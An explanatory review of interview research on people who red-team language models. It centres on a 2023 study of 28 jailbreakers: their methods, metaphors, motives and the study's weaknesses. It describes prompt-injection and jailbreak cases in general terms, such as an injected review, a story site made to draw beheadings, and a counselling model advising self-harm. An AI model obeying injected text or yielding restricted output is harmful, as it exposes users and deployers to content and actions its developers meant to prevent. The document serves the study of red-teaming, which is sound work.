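# Interview Studies of the People Who Red-Team Language Models: Who They Are, Why They Do It and How They Work

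## What red-teaming a language model means, and how interviews are used to study it

Red teaming means attacking a system on behalf of its defenders, or of the public, to find its weaknesses. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that continues or answers the text it receives, so most attacks on it are written. Testers type questions, stories and arguments into a chatbot to try to make it produce something its developer did not want. Hobbyists, artists, academics and paid testers took this up from late 2022, when chatbots became easy to access. A few research teams have interviewed some of them about who they are, why they do it and how they work, and those interviewed mostly say they mean no harm.

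### What the testers are up against

A chat model replies to text that a person gives it, called the prompt. It builds the reply one fragment at a time, calculating a likely next fragment from all the text so far, including what it has already written. It learns to do this in pre-training, when the developer runs an enormous amount of text through it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, calls the result a base model, which holds a broad range of information but is not yet adapted to a use. Developers adapt it in post-training. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes a typical process in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. People write ideal replies for the model to imitate. People also compare outputs and mark the better one, and further training then rewards the model for producing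 the kind of output they preferred.

A language model trained on text from across the internet can produce many things its developer doesn't want it to. A system that writes working code can help write malware, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, and one that summarises scientific papers might help someone plan an attack. Hateful or pornographic replies are a more everyday worry, and a shop may want the chatbot on its website to discuss only shop business. So developers add safeguards. Post-training can make the model refuse certain requests. The developer can also write a system prompt, a standing set of instructions placed before the user's text. NIST's example describes the model as a helpful financial assistant who answers concisely. Filters can check the text going in or coming out. Restricted output is whatever the developer intended the model to refuse or avoid,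 whether or not it would hurt anyone.

Filters are part of the system around the model, and people often confuse the model with the system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Someone who attacks ChatGPT attacks the whole system and usually cannot see which part produced a refusal, so testers' explanations of why a trick worked are often guesses, even if they are good ones.

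A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to produce restricted output. For example, suppose a museum runs a quiz chatbot for schoolchildren, and its system prompt forbids giving away an answer before the child has tried twice. A pupil who persuades the chatbot to name the capital of Mongolia straight away has jailbroken it.

Prompt injection is a slightly different idea, in which a model treats untrusted text as an instruction that overrides the developer's. Suppose a chatbot summarises restaurant reviews, and a reviewer slips a line into his review asking the chatbot to make every summary rhyme. If the summaries start to rhyme, the injection has worked, even though the diner reading them did nothing unusual. NIST traces many such weaknesses to LLMs receiving instructions and data through the same channel. The developer's rules, the user's question and the review all reach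 the model as one run of words, with no reliable marking of which words have authority.

In practice the two terms overlap. NIST itself describes an attacker who injects a jailbreak, and several of the 28 people interviewed for the earliest interview study, *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), used "prompt injection" as a general name for the activity.

### From war games to the chat window

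The US military coined the term "red team" for members of its own forces who played the enemy in war games. During the Cold War the presumed enemy was the Soviet Union, hence the colour. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) recount this history in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*. They also mention an older parallel, the Devil's Advocate, whom the Catholic Church appointed in the thirteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood. Information security borrowed the term from the military. In that field, the red team breaks into an organisation's computers as a criminal or a spy might, and the blue team defends and repairs them. AI developers took the term from security and broadened its meaning. Their red teams look for ways into a system, but they also provoke a model into saying offensive or false things that an ordinary user might run into by accident.

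No one has settled what the new meaning of red teaming covers. NIST defines AI red teaming as a structured testing effort, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. Inie and colleagues require only the semi-structured use of different techniques to generate adversarial content on purpose, but they add that testers share their findings with peers to benefit model development and public knowledge. They also require the absence of malice, so a fraudster who typed exactly the same jailbreak as a red teamer would not be red teaming. A hobbyist who posts screenshots fits this definition but hardly fits NIST's. If an employee's findings never leave the company, the work easily fits NIST's definition, but it fits Inie and colleagues' only if coworkers count as peers. The definition a research team starts from determines whom it invites to interviews, and so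 affects everything its study reports.

People attacked machine-learning models long before ChatGPT. Inie and colleagues recall a demonstration in which changes too small for a person to notice made an image classifier label any picture as an ostrich. That kind of attack took real technical skill, whereas people can attack a chatbot in ordinary language. The chatbot also replies in ordinary language, so anyone who can read the reply can judge whether the attack worked. People shared jailbreaks as screenshots on Twitter and Reddit, and others copied and changed them. Gillespie and colleagues report that more than 2,000 volunteers attacked leading models at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, where the organisers had removed enough technical hurdles for novices to join in, even children who had never programmed.

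### Why researchers ask instead of counting

Prompts are easy to collect. Liu and colleagues, whose work Inie and colleagues discuss, took 78 jailbreaks from a single website and sorted them into ten patterns. But a collection of finished prompts does not show which attempts the writers abandoned, why they chose one wording over another, or how they understood the model.

Qualitative research is the usual tool for questions of that sort. *How to use and assess qualitative research methods* (Busetto, Wick and Gumbinger, 2020) gives the example of an Australian study of why patients from Aboriginal communities often came late, or not at all, to specialist hospital services. Interviews with patients and staff showed that transport was one of the biggest barriers, and that some towns had no bus to the hospital. A survey could have measured the lateness and tested explanations that somebody already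 suspected, but it would have missed the lack of buses unless it included a question about them. Red teaming was in a similar position in late 2022, because nobody knew enough about it to write the questionnaire.

Observing testers at work is better than interviewing them for some purposes, but *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for choosing interviews. Red-teaming is hard to observe because companies do it in private and academics tend to keep their work confidential until they publish. Observation is also poor at revealing the reasons and trade-offs behind what people do.

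These studies nearly always use semi-structured interviews. The researcher prepares a guide with topics and open questions, but changes the order and wording in response to the answers, skips what does not apply and asks follow-up questions such as "Then what happened?" The researcher also revises the guide after learning from early interviews what later ones should cover.

Interview studies use non-random samples. In purposive sampling, researchers pick the people they judge most informative, and in snowball sampling, each participant suggests others. Moser and Korstjens (2017), in *Series: Practical guidance to qualitative research*, state that the needs of the analysis determine such a sample, and representativeness is secondary. This is a sensible way to find people who know an obscure activity well and can talk about it. But because participants suggest people they know, snowball sampling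 is likely to miss a tester who belongs to no forum and has never posted anything.

### From a sentence to a theory

Researchers reduce many hours of interview transcripts by coding them, which means labeling passages and then grouping the labels into categories. Grounded theory is a method that builds an explanation of an activity from the data instead of testing a prior hypothesis. Coding in grounded theory traditionally has three stages, called open, axial and selective.

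A hypothetical tester might say, "I saw somebody's screenshot of getting past it, and I was up until three because I wanted to find my own way in."

In open coding, an analyst gives short labels to what the speaker says. This sentence might get the labels *seeing others' results*, *losing track of time* and *wanting one's own solution*. At this stage the labels stay close to the speaker's words, and there may be hundreds of them, many overlapping.

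In axial coding, the analyst looks for relations among the labels. *Medication supply chain resilience during disasters*, a grounded theory study from a different field, lists questions for this stage, including why something happened, how, when and with what results. If other testers talked about posting their successes or improving a stranger's prompt, the analyst could group these labels with the ones above into a category, *friendly rivalry*, and note its conditions and consequences. People can only compete this way where results are public, and competing leads them to publish more results.

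In selective coding, the analyst picks a core category and relates the others to it. Here the core category might be *a shared puzzle*, and the theory would be roughly that people keep attacking chatbots because each published success sets a problem for the next person, so the activity sustains itself as long as people share their results. One sentence from one tester is not enough to support this, so the analyst has to compare it with the other interviews. A tester who works alone for months and shows nobody anything would force a change to the theory. But the theory now goes beyond what the first tester said. It implies, for instance, that interest would fade if people stopped sharing, which somebody could check.

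Some researchers divide the stages differently. *How to do a grounded theory study* follows the sociologist Kathy Charmaz. In her method, analysts move from initial to focused to theoretical coding, preferably using verbs ending in "-ing" as labels to stay focused on what people are doing.

Thematic analysis begins in the same way but need not produce a theory. An analyst could simply report friendly rivalry as a recurring theme, describe its variants and quote a few testers. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues used this method. Two of them coded the first few interviews separately, merged their labels into a single codebook and applied it to the rest. Another analyst might have labeled the invented sentence *obsession* or *pride* and reached a different result. A second coder makes such choices visible and open to argument but does not eliminate them.

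Researchers commonly stop interviewing when they reach saturation, the point at which further interviews add little to the categories in their analysis. In *Saturation in qualitative research*, Saunders, Sim and colleagues (2017) found four meanings of the term in use. Glaser and Strauss, the sociologists who introduced it in 1967, meant that new data no longer help to develop a category. Other researchers mean that no new labels appear, that the data contain enough examples of labels fixed in advance, or just that the interviewer keeps hearing the same things. Saunders and colleagues argue that a claim of saturation, in any of these senses, is a prediction about what further interviews would show.

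Snowball sampling makes that prediction riskier. Testers who learned from each other on the same forum will start to repeat one another quite soon, so the categories will look full. Glaser and Strauss told researchers to seek out groups that would increase the diversity of the data. A study's report of saturation is therefore more convincing if the researchers looked for people who would disagree with those they had already interviewed. The number of interviews is a weaker guide to saturation. Moser and Korstjens suggest 20 to 30 for a grounded theory study but call their own figures very tentative.

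### What an interview can and cannot establish

One tester who describes and demonstrates a method of attacking a model is enough to prove that the method exists. Inie and colleagues use this argument to explain why they mostly don't report how many participants held a given view. When the aim is to map an activity, they argue, an outlier is as interesting as the average. Interviews are also good evidence of how people explain what they do, what they worry about and what they think they are dealing with.

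Interviews are poor evidence of how common a motive, experience or method is among red-teamers. If half of a purposive sample mention boredom, that doesn't show how common boredom is among testers in general, because the sample includes only people the researchers managed to reach and persuade to take part.

Researchers also can't determine from interviews how well a technique works. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced restricted output. Measuring it requires making many attempts and judging them all by the same standard. A tester who says that a trick "always works" is relying on memory, and people remember their successes better than their failures. The developer may also have changed the model since the tester used it.

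Red teamers may also leave things out of interviews. Busetto and colleagues note that an account may be inaccurate because the speaker misrepresents the facts or is in a position to see only part of what goes on, and that it matters whom the speaker is talking to. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were unlikely to confess to anything illegal. Employees may have signed non-disclosure agreements. People can also make even a harmless motive sound better, since "I was curious" is easier to say to a researcher than "I wanted the attention".

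Researchers can narrow this gap by examining participants' work as well as asking about it. Inie and colleagues asked participants to share their screens and attack a model during the call. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues read each participant's published papers and datasets beforehand and based their questions on them. Interviewers can then check a tester's account against a live attack or a public dataset, at least for the part of the work that the tester is willing to show.

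## The first interview study: 28 people who attacked chatbots in 2022 and 2023

In 2022, Leon Derczynski, a computer scientist at the IT University of Copenhagen, became fascinated with people who attacked chatbots to see how they would respond, according to the university's January 2025 announcement, *New ITU research analyses attacks on Large Language Models*. The activity was new, and he thought researchers needed to define it before they could discuss it. He and a colleague, Nanna Inie, decided to interview the attackers, and *Summon a Demon and Bind It* reports the results.

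Inie and colleagues posted a preprint of the study (a text released before a journal has reviewed it) in November 2023, and the journal PLOS ONE published a revised version in January 2025. Both versions report the same interviews, but in the revision the authors changed some labels and softened some claims. A few of those changes affect how far to trust their definition of red teaming.

### Who took part

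Inie and colleagues started their snowball sample with the people most active in online discussions and demonstrations of jailbreaking. They interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for only a few weeks, and stopped there because they judged their categories saturated. They note that the circle of people posting openly about jailbreaks was fairly small, and one participant put its active core at about a dozen people on Twitter. Saturation in this study therefore means that the researchers had heard most of what that circle had to say.

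The participants included an artist, a game designer, a startup founder, professors, software engineers and a penetration tester, who is paid to break into computer systems to find their weaknesses. One worked in inventory at a weed farm and another was not working. Their employers included Microsoft, Google, two AI companies (Robust Intelligence and Scale AI) and several universities. Probably few of them attacked chatbots as a formal job, since companies had barely begun to set up red teams for language models.

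Half of the 28 interviewees had a graduate degree, including eight with a PhD. Two had stopped at high school, one had dropped out of community college and one answered "self-taught". Thirteen were in their thirties. The youngest was a teenager and the oldest two were in their fifties.

Twenty-four of the 28 interviewees were men, two were women, one answered "not male" and one gave no gender. Inie and colleagues approached twelve practitioners who were not men, but only four agreed to an interview. They suggest that women may be scarcer in this activity because it is a kind of tinkering, and earlier research found that women express less interest in tinkering with technology. They leave that question to future research. Much of the skew seems to come from the eight who did not agree. If all twelve had taken part, about a third of the sample would not have been men, instead of a seventh.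 Inie and colleagues don't report how many men declined, so it's hard to tell whether these twelve were more reluctant than the men.

To protect anonymity, Inie and colleagues list job titles and employers separately from the numbered participants, so readers can't check whether, say, security professionals described the work differently from artists. Most participants were happy to be known, though, and the paper thanks 26 of them by name. At least five of these (Simon Willison, Riley Goodside, Kai Greshake, Ian Ribeiro and Hyrum Anderson) wrote or co-wrote work on attacking models that the study cites. The sample therefore includes several people who were creating the field's vocabulary while the researchers were trying to record it.

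### The interviews

Inie and Derczynski conducted the interviews by video call, sometimes together and sometimes alone. The recordings total 1,603 minutes, or about 57 minutes per person. According to the interview guide printed with the preprint, the interviewer first explained that the research was about how people "generate undesirable language model outputs". After a few questions about age, job, gender and education, the interviewer asked what the participant called the activity. Later questions covered its purpose, what counted as a success, what to do when an input fails and how to keep records. The interviewer also asked participants to imagine a toolbox and list what was in it. The interviewers left themselves a note to stay silent for a moment after the participant answered the question about whether anything was missing.

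The researchers describe this format as between a semi-structured and an open-ended interview. They explained the study's aims only at the end, which often led to further discussion. Withholding the aims should make participants less likely to give the answers they think the researchers want, but the effect is limited here because the opening line had already told them that the subject was undesirable output.

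Inie and Derczynski found their first interview, which did not include a live attack, too vague. From then on, they asked participants to demonstrate an attack and explain their thinking as they went. Thinking aloud is a standard way to get at tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people use but can't describe in the abstract. The interview guide lists several kinds of misbehaviour that participants could try to elicit from the chatbot, such as sexism, misinformation or leaking a personal address.

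It also helps the researcher see how participants judge their own results. One participant wrote a system prompt that told the model never to reveal a certain answer. Because he knew both the answer and the rule, he could tell whether an attack had worked. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot usually can't see its instructions and may mistake a made-up secret for a real one.

### From recordings to a theory

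The researchers transcribed the recordings with speech-recognition software, then coded the transcripts by hand in four rounds. After the first round, Inie and Derczynski invited one of their interviewees to join as a coder and co-author. They do not name him in their account of the method, but the third author, Jonathan Stray of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, is among the participants they thank.

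| Round | Interviews | Who coded them |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Inie and Derczynski, together |
| B | 10 | Inie, Derczynski and Stray, each taking a share |
| C | 2 | All three, together |
| D | 13 | Inie alone |

In round C, the three coders also compared their understanding of the labels and wrote descriptions of many of them.

This open coding produced 265 labels, called tags, attached to more than 2,000 passages. Inie and colleagues print the whole list and admit that it is messy. It has sober entries such as "motivation: curiosity" and "responsible disclosure", but also "mindblown", "love" and "LinkedIn Brain". The last comes from a participant's complaint that developers' fixes can make a model's prose unnaturally bland. The researchers grouped the tags into 16 categories but left more than 40 uncategorised, including "persuasion", "ethics" and "safeguards".

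Finally, they put red teaming at the centre of the theory and related everything else to it. Motives and goals lead people to red-team, and the online community influences which strategies they try. One consequence is that developers read the published attacks and block them, so participants saw techniques stop working from one week to the next during the interview period.

### What participants called it, and what they compared it to

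Six participants called the activity prompt engineering, which normally means writing prompts that get good results from a model. Four called it red teaming, four prompt injection, three gaming, three hacking, and only two jailbreaking, the word most newspapers would have used. Many participants used more than one name, and Inie and colleagues recorded at least 18 further terms, from "fairness evaluation" to "spellcasting" and "scrying" (seeing the future in a crystal ball). One participant answered by pointing to a picture of their own, *Promptmancer*, in which a figure with a skull-like face sits at a table, smoking, and moves glowing shapes on the wall without touching them.

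Most of the people interviewed did not use the term "red teaming". The researchers chose it over the more popular "prompt engineering" because ordinary prompt engineering isn't adversarial, and because "engineering" suggests more planning than most participants recognised in their own work. One participant said the work felt more like hacking "in the sense of hacking at something with a machete".

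Inie and colleagues also collected the metaphors participants used when talking about attacks. In the largest group of metaphors, the model is a fortress, and participants talked of getting around walls, bypassing a guard or finding a back door. In the next largest, it is an object in space that can be pushed around or backed into a corner. Other participants spoke of steering or derailing the model, as if it were a vehicle, or of bending and breaking it like a material. Two said that developers had "baked" morality into the model, which the researchers list under "model as cake". One participant talked about subjugating the models and later asked the researchers not to attach his name to that remark, and they withheld his participant number as well.

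The fortress metaphor supports the argument for the name "red teaming", because a red team traditionally looks for holes in a defence. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the authors chose the heading "fortress" themselves to group participants' expressions such as "explore its limit". The nine expressions under that heading come from seven people. Some, like the walls and the guard, clearly describe a fortified place. Others could go elsewhere, and the authors also list "boundary crossing" under a separate metaphor of the model as a landscape. They warn that they did not reproduce every quotation word for word, which makes the wording harder to study. The metaphors do show that many participants imagined some kind of barrier and saw themselves as trying to get past it.

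### The five characteristics

Inie and colleagues define red teaming a language model by five characteristics. It is limit-seeking, non-malicious and manual, it is a team effort, and it requires an "alchemist mindset".

*Limit-seeking* separates red teaming from ordinary use. All the participants also used models in ordinary ways, such as learning the vocabulary of an unfamiliar subject or looking for a recipe for crunchy sweet potato fries. In those cases a good result saved time or was useful. One participant said that in prompt engineering you try to get the model to do what you want, while in red teaming you try to get something you want that its creators did not want. This test is clear in principle, but it depends on knowing what the creators wanted, and they often don't say.

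*Non-malicious* means that participants, by their own account, had no interest in doing harm or breaking the law. In the preprint, Inie and colleagues called this trait "vanilla attacks", after a participant's remark that "lots of harm is done in pretty vanilla kind of attacks". But the participant seems to have meant that ordinary attacks do plenty of damage without anybody writing malware. The published version drops the quotation and changes the label to "non-malicious", which is clearer but describes the attacker's intent rather than the harm to others that the participant was talking about.

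The authors use *manual* to mean that a person, rather than a program, writes the prompts. They find this interesting because they believe it is the first time people have been able to hack computers in everyday language.

The authors call red teaming a *team effort*, even though most participants belonged to no formal team. People borrowed and adapted each other's prompts and were careful to give credit. One participant, who had written a widely read post collecting jailbreaks, worried that the interviewers had the wrong idea about him and insisted that most of the examples were other people's.

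The *alchemist mindset* is a willingness to carry on without understanding why anything works. Some participants called prompts spells and models demons. One said the language of magic reminded him that he was throwing things at a wall to see what stuck, and stopped him from believing his own hype about the models. He also compared the opening of a prompt to summoning something before commanding it, which gave the study its title.

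### How much of the definition comes from the selection

A trait shared by everyone in a sample is evidence about the activity only if people without it could have been included. For at least three of the five characteristics, that was unlikely or impossible.

*Manual* describes the scope of the study and can't count as a discovery about red teaming. Inie and colleagues write that they "were interested in the manual processes involving humans crafting prompts", so they decided on this trait before they analysed anything. In the same passage they call automated attacks "red teaming efforts", which their definition wouldn't allow. One of the examples they cite there is a paper co-written by Ribeiro, one of their participants, so at least one person in the sample had published work on automating attacks, but the study left that side of the activity out.

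The *team effort* finding has a similar problem. The researchers recruited people through Twitter, Slack, Discord and other participants' recommendations, so it's unsurprising that the participants knew each other's work.

Selecting for openness also affects the *non-malicious* trait, because people who post their attacks under a recognisable name and then agree to a recorded video call are probably less likely to be criminals than people who do neither. The authors reply that they are studying the open sharing of jailbreaks, that red teaming by its nature only imitates real attacks, and that whatever people don't share openly isn't red teaming. That is consistent, but it makes the trait true by definition, so the interviews can't confirm it. They show only that people who fit the description exist and talk about their work in this way.

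The distinction between malicious and non-malicious attacks may also be too sharp. O'Neill (2025), in *F\*ck Around and Find Out*, calls similar behaviour by non-experts "quasi-malicious" and treats it as a way of learning how the models work. That term seems to better describe someone who spends an evening trying to make a chatbot say something vile because it would be funny. The person doesn't want to hurt anyone, but isn't trying to help the developer either.

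*Limit-seeking* is also partly built in, because it is essentially the topic the authors chose. They are open about having told participants that the subject was undesirable output and having mostly left ordinary uses out of the analysis.

The *alchemist mindset* is the most surprising of the five, and nobody seems to have been looking for it at the start. Dolan (2025), in *LLM red teamers*, quotes Inie as saying that more senior interviewees were more likely to use arcane language. If this is right, it counts against the idea that magic is just how beginners talk about things they haven't learned yet. But readers can't check it, because the study separates job titles from quotations. The participant who explained the magic vocabulary at length said it came from Twitter group chats, so it may be the slang of one group of friends. Other testers might have been equally puzzled by the models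 but described them without magical terms. The finding that people were working by trial and error on something they did not understand is more likely to hold outside the group.

The change of title makes these problems worse. The preprint's title refers to red teaming "in the wild", a phrase Inie and colleagues added to acknowledge that they had studied people working without formal requirements. The published title drops the phrase and describes a theory of "LLM red teaming" in general. Inie and colleagues still caution that strategies may differ in formal settings, but someone who reads only the title and abstract would miss that.

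By the time of publication, Derczynski was also at the chip company NVIDIA. Its blog post *Defining LLM Red Teaming* repeats the five characteristics and strengthens one of them to "never malicious", but then adopts a different definition for the company. Under that definition, red teaming is roughly the systematic testing of AI models, and systems containing them, for vulnerabilities and behaviours that pose a risk. Testers don't have to work by hand or share their results with a community, and systematic testing fits poorly with throwing things at a wall. The post also promotes garak, a tool that runs attacks automatically. Derczynski and Inie are both among garak's authors, and its full name begins "Generative AI Red-Teaming".

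Others also use the term for automated testing. *Automated adversarial red-teaming for evaluating robustness in LLM-based recommender systems* describes red teaming as routine for general-purpose models, and its examples include methods in which one language model writes or refines the attacks on another. Inie and colleagues argue that automation loses part of the craft, because skilled testers rely on intuition and experience that they can't fully put into words. NVIDIA gives the example of a tester who backs off when they sense that a model is about to refuse, or keeps pushing when they sense that it is about to give way. This is a good reason to keep employing human testers, but it doesn't show that automated testing isn't red teaming.

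The five characteristics are a good description of an online community over two months, and a valuable one because nobody can interview those people at that moment again. They work less well as a definition of red teaming, because applied strictly they would exclude a company employee who runs scripted attacks and reports the results only to her manager. Most people in the field would say that she is red teaming.

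The authors accept that many of the attacks they saw no longer work, but they dispute the charge that their study is out of date. In Dolan's article, Inie argues that people's strategies and reasons carry over to new models much better than the wording of a particular attack, and that the general theory held up well between the interviews and publication. As evidence, the published paper cites later researchers who sorted jailbreaks into similar categories. This supports the study's classification of strategies but has no bearing on whether red teamers are non-malicious or think like alchemists.

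### Who did the coding

Stray's double role is unusual. Inie and colleagues say they invited him because his knowledge of "certain societal perspectives" would help the analysis. An insider understands the jokes and jargon, and may notice when a participant is repeating a common line instead of describing an experience. The risk is that his views enter the study twice, first as data and then in the interpretation of everyone else's data. For example, if he saw the activity as a public-spirited team effort, he might have been quick to find that view in other people's transcripts.

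Inie and Derczynski coded his interview together before he joined, which limits the damage because he was not the first to interpret his own words. He also worked with them on only the middle two rounds, 12 interviews in all. But in round C he helped to agree the meanings of the tags, just before Inie applied them to the last 13 interviews. He therefore probably influenced the results more than the number of transcripts he read would suggest, though there is no sign that he changed any particular finding.

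The bigger weakness is that only five of the 28 interviews had two or more people coding them together. The paper openly reports that Inie coded 13 alone, and the ten in round B also had one coder each. According to the preprint's list of contributions, Inie also did the analysis and built the theory by herself. The paper gives no figure for how often the coders agreed. Many grounded theorists wouldn't expect one, since they regard coding as interpretation, not measurement, but without it a reader has to trust that the tags are consistent.

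This also affects the claim of saturation. Whether an interview adds anything new depends on what the coder notices, and a coder who has just defined several hundred tags will tend to read the next transcript in terms of them. Inie and Derczynski discussed each interview right after recording it and could go back to the video, and the full list of tags is available to inspect. A second coder on even four or five of the last 13 interviews would have been a better safeguard than any of these.

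### The case against counting

Inie and colleagues rarely give numbers for their findings, and they defend this choice in a section of the paper. They use "most" for more than 14 participants, "many" or "several" for 7 to 13, "some" for 4 to 6 and "few" for 2 or 3, which leaves no term for exactly 14. These terms cover only what people said in the interview, since the researchers can't know what people thought but didn't mention.

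Their first argument is that a grounded theory comes before any hypothesis, so statistical tests of its claims belong in later studies. In Dolan's article, Inie calls measuring effects "useless until you know what to measure". Their second argument is that opinions can't be counted in units. In the preprint, Inie and colleagues ask whether one participant who is strongly concerned about the effect of language models on society and another who is slightly concerned add up to one and a half concerned participants.

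These arguments are persuasive for strategies, where one working example is enough, but less persuasive for the definition. Defining an activity by five "common characteristics" implies that they are common, which raises the question of how common. The one-and-a-half-participants puzzle shows that strength of feeling is hard to add up, but researchers can still count how many people raised a subject. The authors must have done so to choose between "some" and "many", and they give exact figures for the names people used. In the preprint, they "explicitly abstain" from giving numbers of participants, which the published version changes to "mostly abstain".

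To support their claim that red-teaming is a team effort, Inie and colleagues write that "many" participants mentioned finding inspiration in other people's prompts. Their key defines "many" as between 7 and 13 people, which is less than half of a sample recruited largely through its members' connections to each other. The others may have taken it for granted, the interviewer may never have brought it up, or some may have worked alone. An exact count, and the number of people asked, would have helped readers choose between these explanations.

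## Why they do it: curiosity, fun, concern, pay and recognition

Most of the 28 people Inie and colleagues interviewed attacked chatbots in their own time. To explain why, the researchers separate goals from motivations. A goal is a future event that a person can work towards and measure, such as getting a chatbot to explain how to raise the dead. A motivation is the build-up of past experience that makes someone want to reach a goal. Someone who loves puzzles and someone who fears AI could both try to get the same forbidden answer, so you couldn't tell from a transcript which of them wrote it.

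Inie and colleagues also divide motivations into intrinsic, where the activity itself interests or pleases people, and extrinsic, where they want something else out of it, such as a reward. They count curiosity, fun and concern about harm as intrinsic, and professional and social rewards as extrinsic.

Concern is an odd fit among the intrinsic motives. Someone who breaks a chatbot to warn the public should be just as satisfied if another person does it, so concern looks extrinsic by the researchers' own definition. This matters a little because their abstract calls red teaming "highly intrinsically motivated". That claim still holds if concern is counted as extrinsic, since most participants said they did it for fun, but it then rests on curiosity and fun alone.

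### Curiosity and fun

One participant said he would start by idly wondering whether the model would do something, then fall into a sort of trance of trial and error. He would "get trapped for an hour or two" on something he hadn't meant to try. Other people's curiosity was more serious. One was trying to work out how the technology would affect him, and another said nothing else in his career had been in such a morally grey area.

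Another participant, when asked about the purpose, answered, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Much of the fun came from surprise. One man wanted a fight scene between Tom Bombadil, the singing woodsman from *The Lord of the Rings*, and Drax, a Marvel superhero. When he didn't get it, he asked for a story in which the two sit in the woods and discuss their inner feelings. He found the result funnier than a fight would have been, though a researcher measuring attack success rates would have recorded a failure.

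Some participants preferred a contest with a clear way to win. Inie and colleagues distinguish this from open-ended tinkering, which they found more typical.

### Concern

Participants' worries ranged from mild to apocalyptic. One did not want Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, or anyone else to believe that OpenAI had its models under control. He wanted to show that the models "will break down immediately" when a clever person attacks them. Another hoped to help set good practices in a field that had almost none. A third worried about prompt injection. Nobody had a fix for it, so he thought that there were applications developers shouldn't build and that somebody had to tell them so.

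Someone who red-teams a model out of concern, unlike someone who is only curious, needs other people to see the failure. Concern is therefore hard to separate from the desire for recognition, because a widely shared screenshot serves both.

### Work and recognition

Some participants had a professional reason because they worked on a company's red team or did research on security, safety or language processing. One called this reason "monetary incentives". Another wanted to keep working in language processing and thought he needed to understand the new models quickly. A third said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this."

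That last participant is the man who described getting trapped for an hour or two. Because one person can have reasons in several categories, the 28 participants can't be divided into "curious types" and careerists.

Many participants also mentioned social credit, either for contributing something useful to the discussion or for getting attention online. One had asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and recalled that "100,000 people saw that or something". Hobbyists said they sometimes spent a whole day on an attack if they planned to write about it. Most estimated that they otherwise spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon.

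Participants gave these answers about social credit after the interviewers asked explicitly about extrinsic motivations. The question may have led some to admit wanting attention when they would otherwise have kept quiet, and others to agree to a motive that mattered little to them. The interviews are good evidence that recognition was one of the rewards, but they don't show how it ranked against curiosity.

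### Artists and performers

Some participants probed a model's limits as part of making art, and they treated the model and its output as a new medium. One artist answered the question about naming the activity with a picture, *Promptmancer*, and called it "a visual exploration of what it feels like to work with these systems". Inie and colleagues connect the title with divination, as if the figure in the picture were conjuring forces by writing prompts. They read the figure's cigarette as a hint of the sweatshop, or at least as a sign that this magic is ordinary and earthly.

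For another participant, who used to do improvised comedy, the play included publishing a piece, watching the response and interacting with the people who responded. A different participant compared the Twitter circle to improv because people kept returning to the same idea and adding to it.

The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation doesn't fit performers well. Attention from strangers is a standard example of an extrinsic reward, but an improviser also needs the strangers' replies as material for the next piece. Inie and colleagues divide this single activity by listing content for an audience as a goal and social credit as a motivation.

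It's also doubtful whether all of this was red teaming. OpenAI had no obvious reason to prevent silly output such as Chaucerian rap. One participant said that if she wanted output that was weird but not necessarily distasteful, she would just call it "analyzing, probing, experimenting". Some of the pleasure that people described may have come from playing with chatbots in general rather than from getting past safeguards.

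### Games, content and risks

Participants' goals fell into three groups: games, content to share and the discovery of risks. One participant said that finding something worth doing was a large part of the problem, and that he had plenty of ideas once somebody gave him a goal.

In games, the goal is set in advance. Players tried to get a model to explain how to raise the dead, to prescribe human flesh as a cure for a disease, or to say how to turn the world into paper clips, a reference to a well-known thought experiment about an AI with a trivial aim and too much power. With goals like these, a player can show that a safeguard failed without producing anything a reader could use. This was not true of games where the goal was to get drug recipes or ways to evade tax. One participant set such challenges for his friends and family, which he could hardly have done with earlier kinds of hacking.

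Content meant social media posts, blog articles and art. The risks people looked for were bias, toxic language, untruthful answers and security holes such as leaked passwords. Many hobbyists wanted to expose these risks so that developers would keep them out of later systems, a long-term goal they share with professionals.

A participant's goal also determined what counted as success. Professionals looked for ways the model failed, while hobbyists often just wanted it to do what they asked.

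### Who receives the harm, and whether anyone sought it

The interviewers did not ask directly about harm, but participants kept bringing it up. Inie and colleagues found two distinctions in what participants said: whether the person writing the prompt was trying to get the harmful result, and whether the result falls on that person or on somebody else. The table here shows the four combinations, with some of the participants' examples.

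| | Falls on the prompter | Falls on others |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompter sought it** | Ideas for tax evasion; cheating at homework | Spam; phone scams; automated hacking |
| **Prompter did not seek it** | Relying on false information; advice to self-harm | Reinforced bias; worse performance for some groups |

One participant's story shows how the table works. He had come across a website that wrote and illustrated children's stories on request, for example about a princess who meets a frog. The site was vulnerable to prompt injection. He explained the attack to someone else, who tried it, and the site began producing pictures of people being beheaded.

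The same picture could belong in any of the four cells, depending on whether the user sought it and who sees it. If an adult attacker seeks out the pictures and sees them alone on his own screen, they belong in the top left, and few people would call him a victim. If the site also shows them publicly and a child finds them, they move to the top right. The other two cells can be filled without any attack. If a child asks for a story about a knight and the model draws a beheading because knights have swords, the picture goes in the bottom left, because the child sees it but did not seek it. If a teacher asks for the story and projects it to a class without checking, the picture goes in the bottom right.

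The columns show who is immediately subject to the output, and Inie and colleagues deliberately write "subject" instead of "victim". Ideas for crimes are therefore in the left column, although any crime that followed would probably hurt someone else. The left column also includes one of the worst cases in the interviews, in which a participant testing a counselling model told it about some ordinary problems and it replied that he should probably kill himself.

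Whether eliciting an output on purpose makes it less harmful depends on the output. A person who spends twenty turns getting a model to say something vile is unlikely to be shocked when it does. If the model reveals private information after twenty turns, the effort required is less reassuring, because nobody can predict how many turns the next leak will take.

### Doubts about offensive text

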